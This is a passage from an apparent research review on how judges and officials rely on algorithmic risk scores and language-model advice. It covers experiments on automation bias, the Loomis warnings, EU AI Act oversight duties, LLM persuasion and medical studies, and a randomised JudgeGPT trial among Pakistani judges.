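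In a follow-up, *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, Green and Chen tried different ways of showing the score to 1,156 people judging bail cases and 732 judging loans. Most versions improved accuracy. The best made people write down their own estimate before they saw the score and then let them revise it. No version, including one that explained the score, taught people when to rely on it. One group learned the actual outcome after each case, and in the bail cases this group did no better than people without a score. That makes it less likely that feedback would teach people when to trust a model, though 40 cases is not much practice.

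### How a score can change what people care about

A score can also change how much weight someone gives to risk, even if they already have a forecast in mind. If people detain more defendants after seeing scores, they may think these defendants are riskier, or they may have become less willing to accept the same risk. The second change alters the court's policy even if every forecast becomes more accurate.

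*Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (Green and Chen, 2021) describes an experiment on whether seeing a risk score changes people's decisions apart from changing their estimates of the risk. Of the 2,140 online participants, some judged bail cases and others judged applications for government home improvement loans. In each setting, a quarter of the participants estimated the risk and the rest decided whether to detain the defendant or, for loans, refuse the application. Half of each group saw a score. Green and Chen used the average estimate for a case to measure how risky the deciders believed it was, then tested whether people who saw the score decided differently at the same believed risk.

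The risk score was only a percentage, with no recommendation. In bail cases, it made people respond more sharply to increases in risk, which widened the racial gap in detention by 1.9% in the researchers' simulations. In loan cases, it made people more cautious at every level of risk, and the simulated amount of aid fell by 8.3%.

The researchers relied on risk estimates from people other than the deciders, and paid these people for accuracy. If the deciders interpreted the scores differently from these people, some of the apparent change in values is really a difference in forecasts. This weakness is hard to avoid, because asking the deciders for their own estimates would have drawn their attention to risk.

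Judges have shown a related pattern. In *Impact of Risk Assessment on Judges' Fairness in Sentencing Relatively Poor Defendants*, Skeem, Scurich and Monahan (2020) gave 340 judges a hypothetical sentencing case. Green and Chen report that adding a risk assessment made the judges more likely to incarcerate a poor defendant and less likely to incarcerate a better-off one. This may be because poverty, like youth in Virginia, can count for or against a defendant at sentencing. A judge who would otherwise see hardship as a reason for mercy may, when shown a score, see it as a cause of future crime. The participants were real judges, though they were deciding a written case outside a courtroom. An average across all defendants could hide the opposite effects on the two groups.

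### Following advice that fits a belief

Selective adherence means following advice mainly when it fits what the decision-maker already believes. Judges who do this could make more accurate decisions for one group than for another, even when the score they consult is equally accurate for both.

*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three Dutch experiments on automation bias and selective adherence. In the first, 605 participants followed a prediction no more often when it came from an algorithm than when the same prediction came from a human expert. The second, with 904 participants, repeated this result and also found that participants followed advice more when it matched stereotypes about the group of the person being assessed, whether the advice came from a human or an algorithm.

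This may not contradict the aviation research, because the studies made different comparisons. Skitka and her colleagues compared people who had an aid with people who had none. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc compared two sources of advice, so their result leaves open whether people follow both too readily. It suggests that judges may respond to a risk score with no more bias than they do to a probation officer's opinion.

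The third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, found no selective adherence. It took place shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but civil servants differ from the public in other ways, and no officials took the test before the scandal.

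In the American bail experiment, Green and Chen found something similar to selective adherence. When the score was higher than participants' own estimates, participants moved 68% of the way towards it for Black defendants and 54% for white defendants. When it was lower, they moved about the same distance for both. Participants also went above the score in 30% of predictions about Black defendants and 22% of predictions about white defendants. This second gap disappeared once Green and Chen allowed for facts such as earlier arrests and missed court dates. Participants seem to have raised their estimates because of a criminal record that the score already included, and Black defendants in the sample had longer records on average. People can therefore treat one group more harshly by counting criminal records twice, without reacting to race itself.

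### Why people over-rely in experiments and override in court

Over-reliance means accepting wrong advice, and courts that override too much reject right advice. These are separate rates in the earlier formula, *r* and *s*, and the same judge can do badly on both, as the invented judges with model A did. The online workers are a real example of mixed use. They gave the score more weight than their own view but would still have done better by following it entirely.

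Judges also have much more information than participants in experiments. In the bail experiments, participants saw five facts that the score already used, plus the defendant's race and gender, so they had almost no good reason to depart from the score. A judge who has read the police account or heard a lawyer has more reasons, good or bad, to override it.

Some of this information enters the score before the judge sees it. Riley (2024), in *Overriding (In)justice*, interviewed 74 people who work in pretrial courts, most of them in Virginia, and found that the officers who calculate scores also change them. One officer used his own definition of having a job because he thought the official question was really about how people spend their time. Officers can also formally override a score and give a reason. A judge who accepts such a score is partly deferring to an officer. Interviewees also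 told Riley that judges may hold a missing score against defendants who seem to have refused an interview, though some jail staff falsely reported refusals.

*Check the box!* reports that people in flight simulations showed less automation bias when they were accountable for their overall performance or accuracy. Judges have more at stake than online workers, since a judge may lose an election over a bad forecast and an online worker loses only a few cents. But accountability can lead judges to reject good advice as well as bad, as one-sided blame may have done in Kentucky. One-sided blame fits the mid-Atlantic city less well, because judges there overrode recommendations to detain more often than recommendations to release.

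It is less clear that expertise protects judges. Very experienced radiologists resisted wrong advice better than novices but still accepted a lot of it. Green and Chen cite research in which judges showed many of the same biases as lay people, and a study in which experts made worse use of algorithmic forecasts than lay people did. Some skilled officials seem to override recommendations usefully. *Striking a Balance* (Assamidanov and Powell, 2023), a working paper, examines people released on parole in Georgia from 2013 to 2015, when officers received a recommended level of supervision based on a risk score from 1 to 10. In 8,352 cases near the cut-offs, officers departed from the recommendation 2,195 times. Choosing stricter supervision than recommended lowered the rate of new arrests, and choosing lighter supervision had no significant effect.

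The stricter overrides may have worked because closer supervision prevents arrests for almost anyone. Showing that the officers picked the right people would require comparing their choices with the same number of stricter placements chosen in some other way. The lenient overrides are slightly better evidence of judgment, since they saved the officers effort without a clear rise in arrests, but arrests may have risen by too little for the study to detect.

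Time pressure is a weaker explanation, because the online workers typically spent less than a minute on each case and many bail judges take a few minutes. The settings differ more in how long people use a tool. The experiments lasted one session, while judges in Virginia had years to lose interest. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, analysed transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that they disregarded scores in the middle of the range and paid attention to extreme ones. Officials like these follow the advice heavily in some cases and ignore it in most, so a single rate of agreement would not describe how they use it.

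### The warnings that *Loomis* requires

The best-known American safeguard against over-reliance is a warning, which the Wisconsin Supreme Court required in *State v. Loomis* (2016). Eric Loomis had received a six-year prison sentence after a judge saw a report from COMPAS, a commercial risk tool. He argued that he could not challenge his score because the company kept its method secret. The court upheld the sentence. It allowed judges to consider the scores but not to use them to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and it required judges to explain what else supports the sentence.

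The court also required any presentence report with a COMPAS score to include written warnings, which cover these points:

- The company has refused to disclose how the tool weighs facts and calculates scores.
- The scores describe groups of offenders and cannot identify a particular person who will reoffend.
- The tool compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody had checked it on Wisconsin's population.
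- Some studies have questioned whether it rates minority offenders as higher risk than it should.
- Its developers built it to help the prison service make decisions after sentencing.

These warnings explain why scores in general may be wrong, but not which scores are wrong or by how much. A judge who takes them seriously could therefore discount every score equally, avoiding some bad advice but also rejecting some good advice. To improve decisions, a warning has to make judges better at distinguishing good advice from bad, which the earlier formula measures as *s* + *r* − 1.

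In *Machine Advice with a Warning about Machine Limitations*, Engel and Grgić-Hlača (2021) tested warnings about a model's limitations on 878 Americans with jury experience, using 50 past cases in which the researchers knew whether the defendant had reoffended within two years. The warnings changed participants' estimates of risk and their confidence, but not their bail decisions, and participants got no better at identifying who would reoffend. Plainer wording made little difference, and neither did telling people how inaccurate the predictions were. When the researchers combined feedback, payment for correct answers and strong graphical warnings, participants followed the advice less, but mostly when it was closer to the truth.

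The participants were not judges, and their task concerned bail, whereas the Wisconsin court required the warnings for sentencing. Judges might know better what to do with a warning about validation studies, but they would also see the same warning in every report, which would make it easy to skip.

Warnings seem to work better when people have something to check. *Check the box!* describes a flight experiment in which participants who learned about automation bias and were told to verify the computer's prompts performed better than a control group. Working in two-person crews did not help. Parasuraman and Manzey's review concludes that instructions cannot prevent automation bias, which is consistent with instructions reducing it. In the cockpit, verifying a prompt means looking at other instruments, but verifying a risk score can mean checking that the criminal record is right, which would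 catch clerical errors without making the forecast more certain.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk systems include those that help judicial authorities research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a case. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or reverse that output. They must also be able to remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, which the article calls automation bias.

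These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amending law, postponed them, as The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports. They now apply from December 2, 2027 to systems on the Act's list of sensitive uses, which includes the courts, and from August 2, 2028 to high-risk AI built into regulated products.

Article 14 goes further than *Loomis* because it covers how the system presents its output and whether a person can check and reverse it. A court tool that links each claim to a page of the file would make oversight easier, as would a report like the PSA's that lists the facts behind the score. But the article's provision on automation bias relies on awareness, and the pilots who shut down a healthy engine knew that a computer message was not enough to justify doing so. The article also sets no standard for how many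 of a system's errors the overseer must catch. A developer could meet the duty with a clear screen, a manual and an override button, and a court could use the system for years without knowing whether its judges override it in the right cases.

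## How written reasoning from a language model differs from a risk score

Article 14 sets the same oversight duties for a system that produces a number and one that produces pages of legal reasoning. The differences between the two matter because most of the evidence on how judges use advice is about numerical advice. A PSA report gives the judge three scores and the nine facts behind them. A language model might give the judge a five-page memo that summarises the file, discusses the law and recommends an outcome.

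The last column of the table is inferred from how each kind of advice works, not from a trial that gave judges both kinds.

| | Risk score | Text from a language model | Should judges rely on the text more or less than on a score? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability | The same facts always give the same score | The answer can change with the question, the instructions and the parties' briefs | Less |
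| Error rate | Known for past defendants with that score | Known for benchmark questions, unknown for this case | Less |
| Inputs | A few fixed facts | The model's selection from the whole file | More for facts it finds, less for the completeness of the picture |
| Later check | A missed court date or new arrest, if the judge releases the defendant | Usually nothing that settles a legal question | Less for the conclusion, more for claims the judge can check in the file |

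### How much the answer changes

Anyone who enters the same facts into the PSA gets the same scores, but a language model usually generates text with some randomness, so the same question can produce different answers. Nielsen, Swoopes and Glassman, in *Law is vulnerable to AI influence; interface design can help*, argue that chat windows hide this by showing one answer at a time. They discuss Kevin Newsom, a federal appeals judge who in 2024 asked chatbots whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping" under an insurance policy. In another case that year, he collected several answers from several models and looked for what they had in common. Comparing answers gives a judge some idea of how much they vary.

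The randomness is easy to exaggerate, though. Katz and Zamir (2026), in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, models from 2024 and 2025, with lay people and legal professionals, including judges. Across six experiments with written cases and about 50,000 decisions, the models varied far less than the people did. The instructions in the prompt affected the models' decisions much more than randomness did. When told to follow the law, the models largely ignored justice, and when told to decide by justice, they disregarded legal rules, whereas the people balanced the two.

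One line in a prompt can therefore determine what kind of answer a judge gets, and in a commercial product the supplier may have written that line. A judge who ran the same prompt ten times might get ten matching answers and conclude from the agreement that the answers were right.

A model's answer can also depend on how well each side's lawyers argue. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) took 15 cases from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland in which appeal judges had disagreed. Four models wrote arguments for each side. Twenty set-ups, differing in the model and how much it reasoned, then decided who should win. Three of the four advocate models also served as judges. The stronger advocate won between 58% and about 70% of the time on average, depending on which model was deciding, compared with the 50% expected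 if the advocate's quality made no difference. When the strongest advocate faced the weakest, it won between 63% and more than 90% of the time.

Larger commercial models were harder to sway. When Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro or GPT-5.1 made the decision, the stronger advocate won about 60% to 63% of the time. A judge should listen to good arguments, so being swayed is sometimes desirable. Suttle and Lillis also warn that a model can look hard to persuade because it can't tell a strong argument from a weak one.

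The PSA gives a defendant the same score no matter how good the defence lawyer is. A model that reads the briefs may favour the better-written one, and so may the judge. The judge could then take the model's agreement as independent confirmation, even though both were responding to the same lawyer. This is an inference, but Kong and colleagues model this kind of double counting.

### Error rates and stated reasons

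A court that uses a risk score can look up how often past defendants with that score missed court. The figure describes a group and covers only people whom judges released, but it gives the judge some idea of how much to rely on the score. A memo from a language model comes with no such figure. The model may have answered 90% of a set of legal questions correctly, but a judge can infer little from that about whether its summary of a particular transcript is accurate.

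The reasons in a memo may not make up for its missing error rate. The facts in a PSA report are the entire basis for its score, but a memo's reasons may not be the basis for its conclusion. The University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* reports that law professor Eric Posner said in an April 2026 lecture that it isn't clear whether a model's stated reasons are what led to its decision.

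If each step of a legal argument holds up, the conclusion is defensible wherever it came from. But a plausible story about why a defendant will miss court does not make the forecast any more accurate. A judge can therefore reasonably rely on a memo's legal argument to the extent that the judge has checked it, although checking takes some of the time the memo was supposed to save.

### What the model selects from the file

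In the mid-Atlantic city, the judges who beat the tool seemed to use information the tool left out. A language model can read that information, including the police account and the defence lawyer's letter, so its advice could be more useful than a score for the same defendant.

The drawback of a written summary is that the judge can't see what the model omitted. A judge who reads a PSA report knows that it covers nine facts and nothing else. A summary of a 300-page file looks complete even if it doesn't mention that the defendant was in hospital on the day of a missed hearing, so a judge who relies on it could make an error of omission without noticing. Nielsen, Swoopes and Glassman therefore suggest that software should highlight the important passages and leave the rest of the document in view.

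An experiment with law students supports highlighting, though for a different reason. *Building a Better Lawyer* (Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues, 2024), a Harvard discussion paper, reports on 206 students recruited from nine US law schools between January and April 2022. Each student read three legal complaints, answered factual questions about them and rated whether the plaintiff should win. Students saw a one-sentence AI summary of each complaint, AI highlighting on the text, both or neither.

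| | Compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Highlighting only | 30% less time (under 16 minutes instead of over 22) |
| Summary only | No significant change in time |
| Both | Faster, but by less than with highlighting alone |

All four groups answered between 85% and 88% of the factual questions correctly. Neither kind of help changed how students rated the plaintiff's case, how much they wrote to explain their rating, or whether they read to the end.

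These results are reassuring, but they don't show how judges would respond to a memo from a current model. The summariser predates ChatGPT, and its one-sentence summaries described the claim without recommending a winner. Two lawyers rated 100 summaries, and the researchers used only complaints from the 58 that both lawyers considered ready for publication. The students therefore saw no bad summaries, so the experiment could not measure over-reliance. With about 50 students in each group, it could also have missed small shifts in their judgments.

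### Testing a model on a question with no later outcome

Researchers could count Llama 3's errors on the Dane County hearings only because there were outcomes to check against, such as whether a defendant on a signature bond came back to court. No later event shows in the same way whether a judge interpreted a statute correctly. A higher court may reverse the ruling, but a reversal is the opinion of another group of judges.

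Researchers can instead measure how changes to a case affect a model's decisions, as Posner and Saran (2025) did in *Judge AI*. They gave GPT-4o, a model from 2024, a simulated war crimes appeal that earlier researchers had given to 31 US federal judges. Its four versions varied whether the defendant came across as sympathetic or unsympathetic and whether the lower court's decision was consistent with precedent. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions, but sympathy did not. The judges showed the opposite pattern, while law students in the same experiment behaved much like GPT-4o. If the judges were divided evenly, only about eight saw each version, so their results are imprecise.

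Posner and Saran also tried to make GPT-4o decide more like a judge. In *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), a summary that Claude drafted and they edited, they report telling it to consider sympathy and asking it to predict how a panel of judges would rule, but GPT-4o kept treating sympathy as legally irrelevant. Katz and Zamir had slightly more success with similar prompts, but their models remained far more rigid than people.

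The test doesn't show whether GPT-4o was the better judge. It followed the law more closely than the judges did, but so did the students, and few people would want them as judges. The answer depends on whether sympathy is a proper reason for a decision, just as the accuracy of Virginia's judges depended on how much youth should count. Other legal tasks come closer to having a right answer. In his lecture, Posner described an experiment on deciding which state's or country's law applies to a dispute. AI models applied the rules consistently and without mistakes, while human judges were inconsistent and sometimes made errors.

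*Judge AI* compares *A*, the model's decision, with *D*(0), the decision of judges without the model. It has no *D*(1), the decision of judges with the model, because no judge read GPT-4o's opinion before ruling. In an invented example, precedent is against a sympathetic defendant, and 60 of 100 judges rule for the defendant anyway, while the model always rules against. If the judges read the model's opinion first, the number ruling for the defendant might fall to 30 because the opinion reminded them of the precedent. The number might also stay at 60 because they expected a machine to follow the rules, or rise to 70 because the opinion's dismissal of sympathy struck them as harsh. The results for the model alone are consistent with all three outcomes.

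The test also compares verdicts, but a judge would read the reasoning. Two models that reach the same verdict could influence a judge differently if one writes a paragraph and the other writes ten pages.

### How persuasive generated text can be

The best recent evidence on that influence comes from political persuasion. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026 with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 text conversations. The experiments used both older models and recent ones, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a UK policy position from 0 to 100, chatted with a persuader and then rated their agreement again. Participants did not know whether the persuader was human.

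In the first experiment, elite competitive debaters, who had prepared for hours and could win cash prizes, moved ratings about 8 points more than a neutral chat did. AI moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Its advantage seems to come from volume, since it wrote about 294 words per reply compared with the debaters' 54. When the researchers limited AI's replies to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters they had coached.

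An AI conversation normally contained about 37 checkable factual claims, and the limits reduced this to about 12. Across the groups of persuaders, the number of claims predicted how far opinions moved better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were also poor at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were wrong was almost unrelated to whether people felt the persuader had made things up (a correlation of 0.05).

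If judges respond in the same way, a longer memo with more claims would persuade them more without being more accurate, and a court could reduce the effect by limiting memo length. This is an inference, and the experiment can't show that shorter text alone would be enough, because it changed the AI's speed as well as the length of its text.

The effect on judges would probably be smaller. The participants were paid volunteers with nothing at stake in the policy, and they heard only one side, while a judge usually hears both. The researchers instructed the models to persuade, while a court would normally ask for a neutral analysis. Hackenburg and colleagues add that humans may be more persuasive in face-to-face settings such as courtrooms.

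Knowledge of an issue offers some protection against persuasion, but perhaps not much. AI's advantage over human persuaders was 5.4 points among people who knew more about the issue and 7.0 among those who knew less. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. That decline is little help to a judge who rules within hours of reading a model's reasoning.

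### Good answers from the model and poor answers from its users

Persuasive text might lead people to follow a model too readily, but a medical experiment points to a different failure. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of medical problems that might arise at home. Participants had to list the possible causes and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some used one of three language models, all from 2024, and the others used whatever they normally would, mostly internet search.

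| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentioned one while talking to a user | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| User's final answer included one | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

People in the control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition compared with people who used a language model. The models alone chose the right next step 56.3% of the time on average. Their users did so no more than 44.2% of the time, which was no better than the control group.

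The table shows two losses. The first occurred during the conversation, when users left out symptoms or the models misread them. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 began with incomplete information. Two users described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

The second loss came after the model had mentioned a relevant condition. On average, models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct, and users listed 1.33, of which 39% were correct. The users' lists were therefore only slightly more accurate than the models' suggestions.

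The models' results alone did not reliably predict how they would rank in conversation with users. Command R+ did worst alone but mentioned a relevant condition most often in conversation, although the margins of error there are about six points either way. Standard tests were no better a guide. Bean and colleagues scored the models on 236 exam questions about the same conditions, and in several cases a model score above 80% corresponded to a user score below 20%. The models did better with simulated users than with real people, and the simulated results only weakly matched the human ones. A court should therefore be wary of testing a tool on simulated judges.

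The first loss may be smaller in court, because software can read the whole file and the model doesn't depend on the judge to describe the case. Expertise may not prevent the second loss, a failure to accept good advice, which the earlier formula measures as *s*. Bean and colleagues cite a study in which physicians with a language model did only marginally better at diagnosis than physicians without one, and both did worse than the model alone. They also cite a finding that radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI than without it, although the AI alone did better than both groups.

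The debt collection experiment by Worledge and colleagues gave a better result than the medical study. Students with a GPT-4.1 assistant did about as well as the assistant alone, or slightly better. The assistant avoided the first loss by reading the file itself, and it reduced the second by quoting the passage behind each answer. The questions were also narrow, and most of the answers were in the file. GPT-4.1 is only about a year newer than the models in the medical study, which suggests that the task and the design of the tool matter at least as much as how recent the model is.

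### Which findings about risk scores should carry over

The framing of advice should also affect judges who consult a language model, and the effect may be stronger than with a risk score. In Kentucky, adding a recommendation to a risk level that judges already knew made them 30–40% more likely to be lenient in marginal cases. With a language model, the judge also frames the advice by choosing the question. Some of the medical users asked questions such as "Could this be related to stress?", which limited what the models could answer. Two judges with the same file could get memos supporting opposite decisions if one asked for reasons to detain and the other for reasons to release.

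Judges will probably also differ in how well they use a language model, although the skills involved may not be the same. The best mid-Atlantic judges seemed to make good use of facts their tool left out, while using a language model well may depend more on giving it the right material and knowing which claims to check. The judges who gain most from one kind of advice may therefore not gain most from the other. Nielsen and colleagues' review of earlier work describes an experiment by Choi and Schwarcz in which a language model helped weaker students more than stronger ones on law exams, and may even have hurt the strongest.

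The evidence that judges' use of risk scores fades applies less directly to language models. Judges in Kentucky drifted back to their old habits, and Virginia's tool lost most of its influence within a few years. Results from the first months with a language model could be just as misleading, but its use may grow, because it can save a judge hours of reading and a risk score saves almost none. Judges may, however, check its summaries less over time. A judge who finds the first 50 accurate has less reason to open the file for the next one, much as people in the automation studies stopped looking for errors in a system that had worked well.

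Of the findings on risk scores, frequent overriding is the least likely to apply to written reasoning. Kentucky's judges overrode the recommendation about two thirds of the time, but they could do so only because it was separate from their own decision and they could see when the two conflicted. A summary has no recommendation to reject, and if it leaves out a fact, the judge decides without that fact. In medical studies, however, users and physicians often failed to adopt good suggestions, so judges may still override a memo that recommends an outcome they dislike. Trials with judges in Pakistan and benefits adjudicators in Colorado offer more direct evidence on how officials use the text.

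Nielsen, Swoopes and Glassman cite a 2024 study by Liu and Li, which found that judges at a court in Shenzhen, China, decided a case first and then asked a language model to write the reasons. The model's arguments always supported the judge's decision, so errors in them were easy to overlook. Even a very accurate model can't correct a wrong decision when it is used this way, because it never gives its own answer. A court that tracked how often its judges departed from the model's text would find almost perfect agreement and could easily mistake it for trust in the model.

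## Trials of language models with judges and benefits adjudicators

Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026), in *Courts of Tomorrow*, randomly assigned access to a language model for everyday work among 1,559 trial judges in Pakistan, about half of the country's total, from 118 district courts. They tracked how the judges used the model, how many cases the courts resolved and how well some of the judges wrote. Judges had to sign up, so the results come from people who were willing to try the tool.

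Pakistan has fewer than two judges for every 100,000 people, compared with 22 in the European Union. The judges in the trial each decided about 120 cases a month, so a tool that saved time could help them a lot even if it didn't make their decisions more accurate.

### JudgeGPT and the three groups of judges

The researchers built JudgeGPT with the Federal Judicial Academy, which trains Pakistan's judges. The chatbot runs on OpenAI's GPT-4 family of models, which first appeared in 2023 and was old by 2026. When a judge asks a question, the software searches 128,292 Pakistani court opinions and 943 statutes by keyword and adds the ten best-matching passages to the question. The model then writes an answer with footnotes that the judge can open to read the passages. Hidden instructions tell the model to cite only the cases it has received.

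| Group | Judges | JudgeGPT | Course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted training | 1,197 | Yes | Using JudgeGPT in a judge's work |
| General training | 180 | Yes | Technology and law |
| Control | 182 | No | Technology and law |

Each course had six 90-minute online evening lectures. In the targeted course, judges practised research, summaries and drafting with JudgeGPT and learned to check its citations against the sources. The general course covered legal search tools, machine learning and bias in AI, but not how to use JudgeGPT.

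The groups are unequal in size because the academy wanted more judges to take the targeted course. It taught the course to 487 judges in March 2024, 492 in September 2024 and 218 in February 2025. The other two groups did not start until February 2025.

### The effect of training on use

The targeted and general groups had the same tool, so a test of JudgeGPT with no judge involved would give the same score for both. But forty weeks after getting access, judges in the targeted group had each sent more than 200 prompts on average, compared with fewer than 50 in the general group, and had logged in nearly 60 times, compared with about 20. The gap in total use is even wider, though most judges in the targeted group got the tool months earlier.

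Use was heaviest in the first weeks and then slowed, but it continued in both groups through all 40 weeks. That is more encouraging than Virginia's experience with its risk tool, though Virginia's judges lost interest over a much longer period.

Even the trained judges sent JudgeGPT only five prompts a week (200 over 40 weeks), while deciding nearly 30 cases a week.

In this trial, "judge alone" means a judge in the control group, who lacked JudgeGPT but had access to other AI and may well have been using ChatGPT. At the start of the trial, only about a quarter of judges said they were familiar with language models. In the survey three months after the course, 55% of the control group said they used AI in their judicial work at least once or twice a week. The share was about 13 points higher in the targeted group and about 5 points higher in the general group, though the 5-point difference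 could be chance.

### What judges asked JudgeGPT to do

The tool kept a log of every conversation, and the researchers sorted these by task. The table shows the average across 805 judges.

| Task | Share of a judge's conversations |
|---|---|
| Answering a general legal question | 40% |
| Improving text the judge had written | 17% |
| Writing new text | 15% |
| Finding statutes or precedents | 12% |
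| Suggesting how to decide a particular case | 8% |
| Summarising or extracting facts from a document | 4% |
| Translation, criticism, personal and other uses | 5% |

One judge asked whether a plaintiff has to appear in person to file a family suit, and another asked how to become Chief Justice. A third described a dispute between two brothers over a business their father may have owned and asked, "what should be the fate of case?"

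The researchers also sorted the conversations by how much of their own work judges delegated to the model. In 17% of an average judge's conversations, the judge had already made the decisions and wanted the model only to write or edit the text. In 18%, the judge asked the model to choose the outcome, supply the reasoning or draft an opinion with little guidance beyond the facts. Mehmood and colleagues conclude that judges do not use JudgeGPT as an autonomous decision-maker, which is true of most conversations. But for a judge who sent 200 prompts, 18% would be more than 30 requests to do a substantial part of the job. In a survey, very few American federal judges said they used AI to inform decisions, though logs record uses that people may not report.

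Judges who took the targeted course devoted a larger share of their conversations to improving text and summarising, and a smaller share to general legal questions, which the course had warned about because wrong answers are hard to spot. But they also used the tool more overall. If general questions fell from half of 50 prompts to 40% of 200, for example, a judge would go from asking 25 to asking 80. The training probably made the average prompt safer while increasing the number of risky prompts.

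### Whether the courts resolved more cases

Pakistan publishes the number of resolved cases by district, not by judge, so the researchers could not directly compare the output of judges in the three groups. They calculated the share of judges in each district who took the targeted course in the first wave, in March 2024. They then tested whether the number of cases resolved rose more in 2024, compared with earlier years, in districts where that share was higher.

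In the median district, about 20% of judges were in the first wave. Compared with having none, this share was associated with 1,848 more resolved cases a year, or 6.3% of the average of about 29,200.

The estimate is surprisingly large for the number of judges involved. An average district has about 20 judges, so a 20% share is four judges. To resolve 1,848 more cases, each of the four would have to resolve about 450 more a year, or nearly 40 more a month on top of the usual 120. That is an increase of almost a third, yet the trained judges used the tool only about once for every five or six cases. The increase is not impossible, because judges spend about 16 hours a week on research and writing, and a prompt that drafts a long judgment can save hours. But the trained judges reported no significant change in those hours or in their workload.

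Part of the effect may come from the 492 judges in the second wave, who got JudgeGPT in September 2024, also within the year being measured. Districts with many judges in the first wave probably tended to have many in the second. The calculation attributes the effects of both waves to the first. That can explain only some of the excess, because the second wave had the tool for less than four months of the year.

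A bigger difficulty is that judges volunteered. If two districts have 20 judges each, and 12 volunteer in one and three in the other, a lottery that picks a third of the volunteers puts 20% of the first district's judges and 5% of the second's in the first wave. That difference comes from how keen the judges were. Keen judges might have resolved more cases in 2024 anyway, especially as Pakistan's judiciary was pushing other technology reforms at the time. The researchers found that districts with high and low shares looked similar in 2023 and that their case numbers had not been moving apart before 2024. Those checks help, but they can't rule out a change that began in 2024.

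The paper's summary statistics also appear to contain an error, since they give the share of trained judges a mean of 1.68 and a maximum of 48, and a share cannot exceed 1. The error may be confined to that table, but if the main analysis used those numbers, a few districts could account for most of the result. The effect remained when any one region was left out, which is somewhat reassuring. An alternative analysis, using the logarithm of the number of trained judges, also found an increase, but with much more uncertainty (0.40 standard deviations, standard error 0.21).

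The direction of the result is more believable than its size. The result also measures JudgeGPT and the targeted course together, since everyone in the first wave got both. The records end in 2024, before the general and control groups started, so nobody yet knows whether judges who got JudgeGPT without the targeted course also resolved more cases.

### Whether the extra decisions were good ones

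The researchers used appeals and a rating of written opinions as proxies for whether a judge decided a case correctly, which the trial did not measure directly.

#### Appeals

Appeals fell slightly in districts with more trained judges. At the median share of trained judges, the estimated fall is about 0.2 appeals per 1,000 resolved cases, from an average of 19.4. The researchers treat this as suggestive because it is not statistically significant under the strictest corrections for testing several outcomes at once. The more important result is that appeals did not rise, as they might have if judges were rushing.

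How reassuring that is depends on who appeals. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 decisions are wrong, and that losing parties appeal 5% of wrong decisions and 1.6% of correct ones. That gives 19.4 appeals per 1,000 decisions, the same as the real average. If the number of wrong decisions rose to 150, appeals would rise to 21.1, and an analysis this precise should detect the increase. But if people decide whether to appeal mainly by whether they can afford it, they might appeal correct and wrong decisions equally often. The number of wrong decisions could then double without any change in appeals.

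These figures also cover only appeals within the district courts. Reversals by higher courts would be better evidence of whether the decisions were sound, but they take years.

#### A model's rating of the opinions

For the second measure, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini compared opinions that the same judge had written before and after the course. It chose the better one on clarity, presentation of the facts, legal reasoning and overall legal quality. It chose the later opinion in about 59% of comparisons for judges who had the targeted training, against 42% for the control group. This difference could be due to chance (p = 0.19 in a test suited to the small sample).

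To check the rating, two Pakistani lawyers each judged the same 90 pairs without knowing which opinion came first. Excluding ties, they agreed with each other on the better opinion 73.0% of the time and with the model 70.6% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. The model was therefore about as good a substitute for a lawyer as a second lawyer would be, but the lawyers themselves disagreed more than a quarter of the time.

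The rating has other weaknesses:

- The opinions came from only 259 judges, who submitted them as part of the course and so may have picked their better work.
- The two opinions in a pair concerned different cases. A reader could say which was better written and argued, but not whether either judge had ruled for the right party.
- A detection tool classified about 15% of the text in the control group's opinions as AI-generated, and the share was about 8 points higher with the targeted training. A language model may prefer prose that resembles its own, though the agreement with the lawyers makes this less of a worry.

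The researchers also estimate that JudgeGPT saves the courts about $38.50 for every dollar spent, because resolving the extra cases without it would take more judges. The estimate depends on the increase in cases resolved, which is uncertain, and gives a wrongly decided case the same value as a correct one.

### Unemployment claims in Colorado

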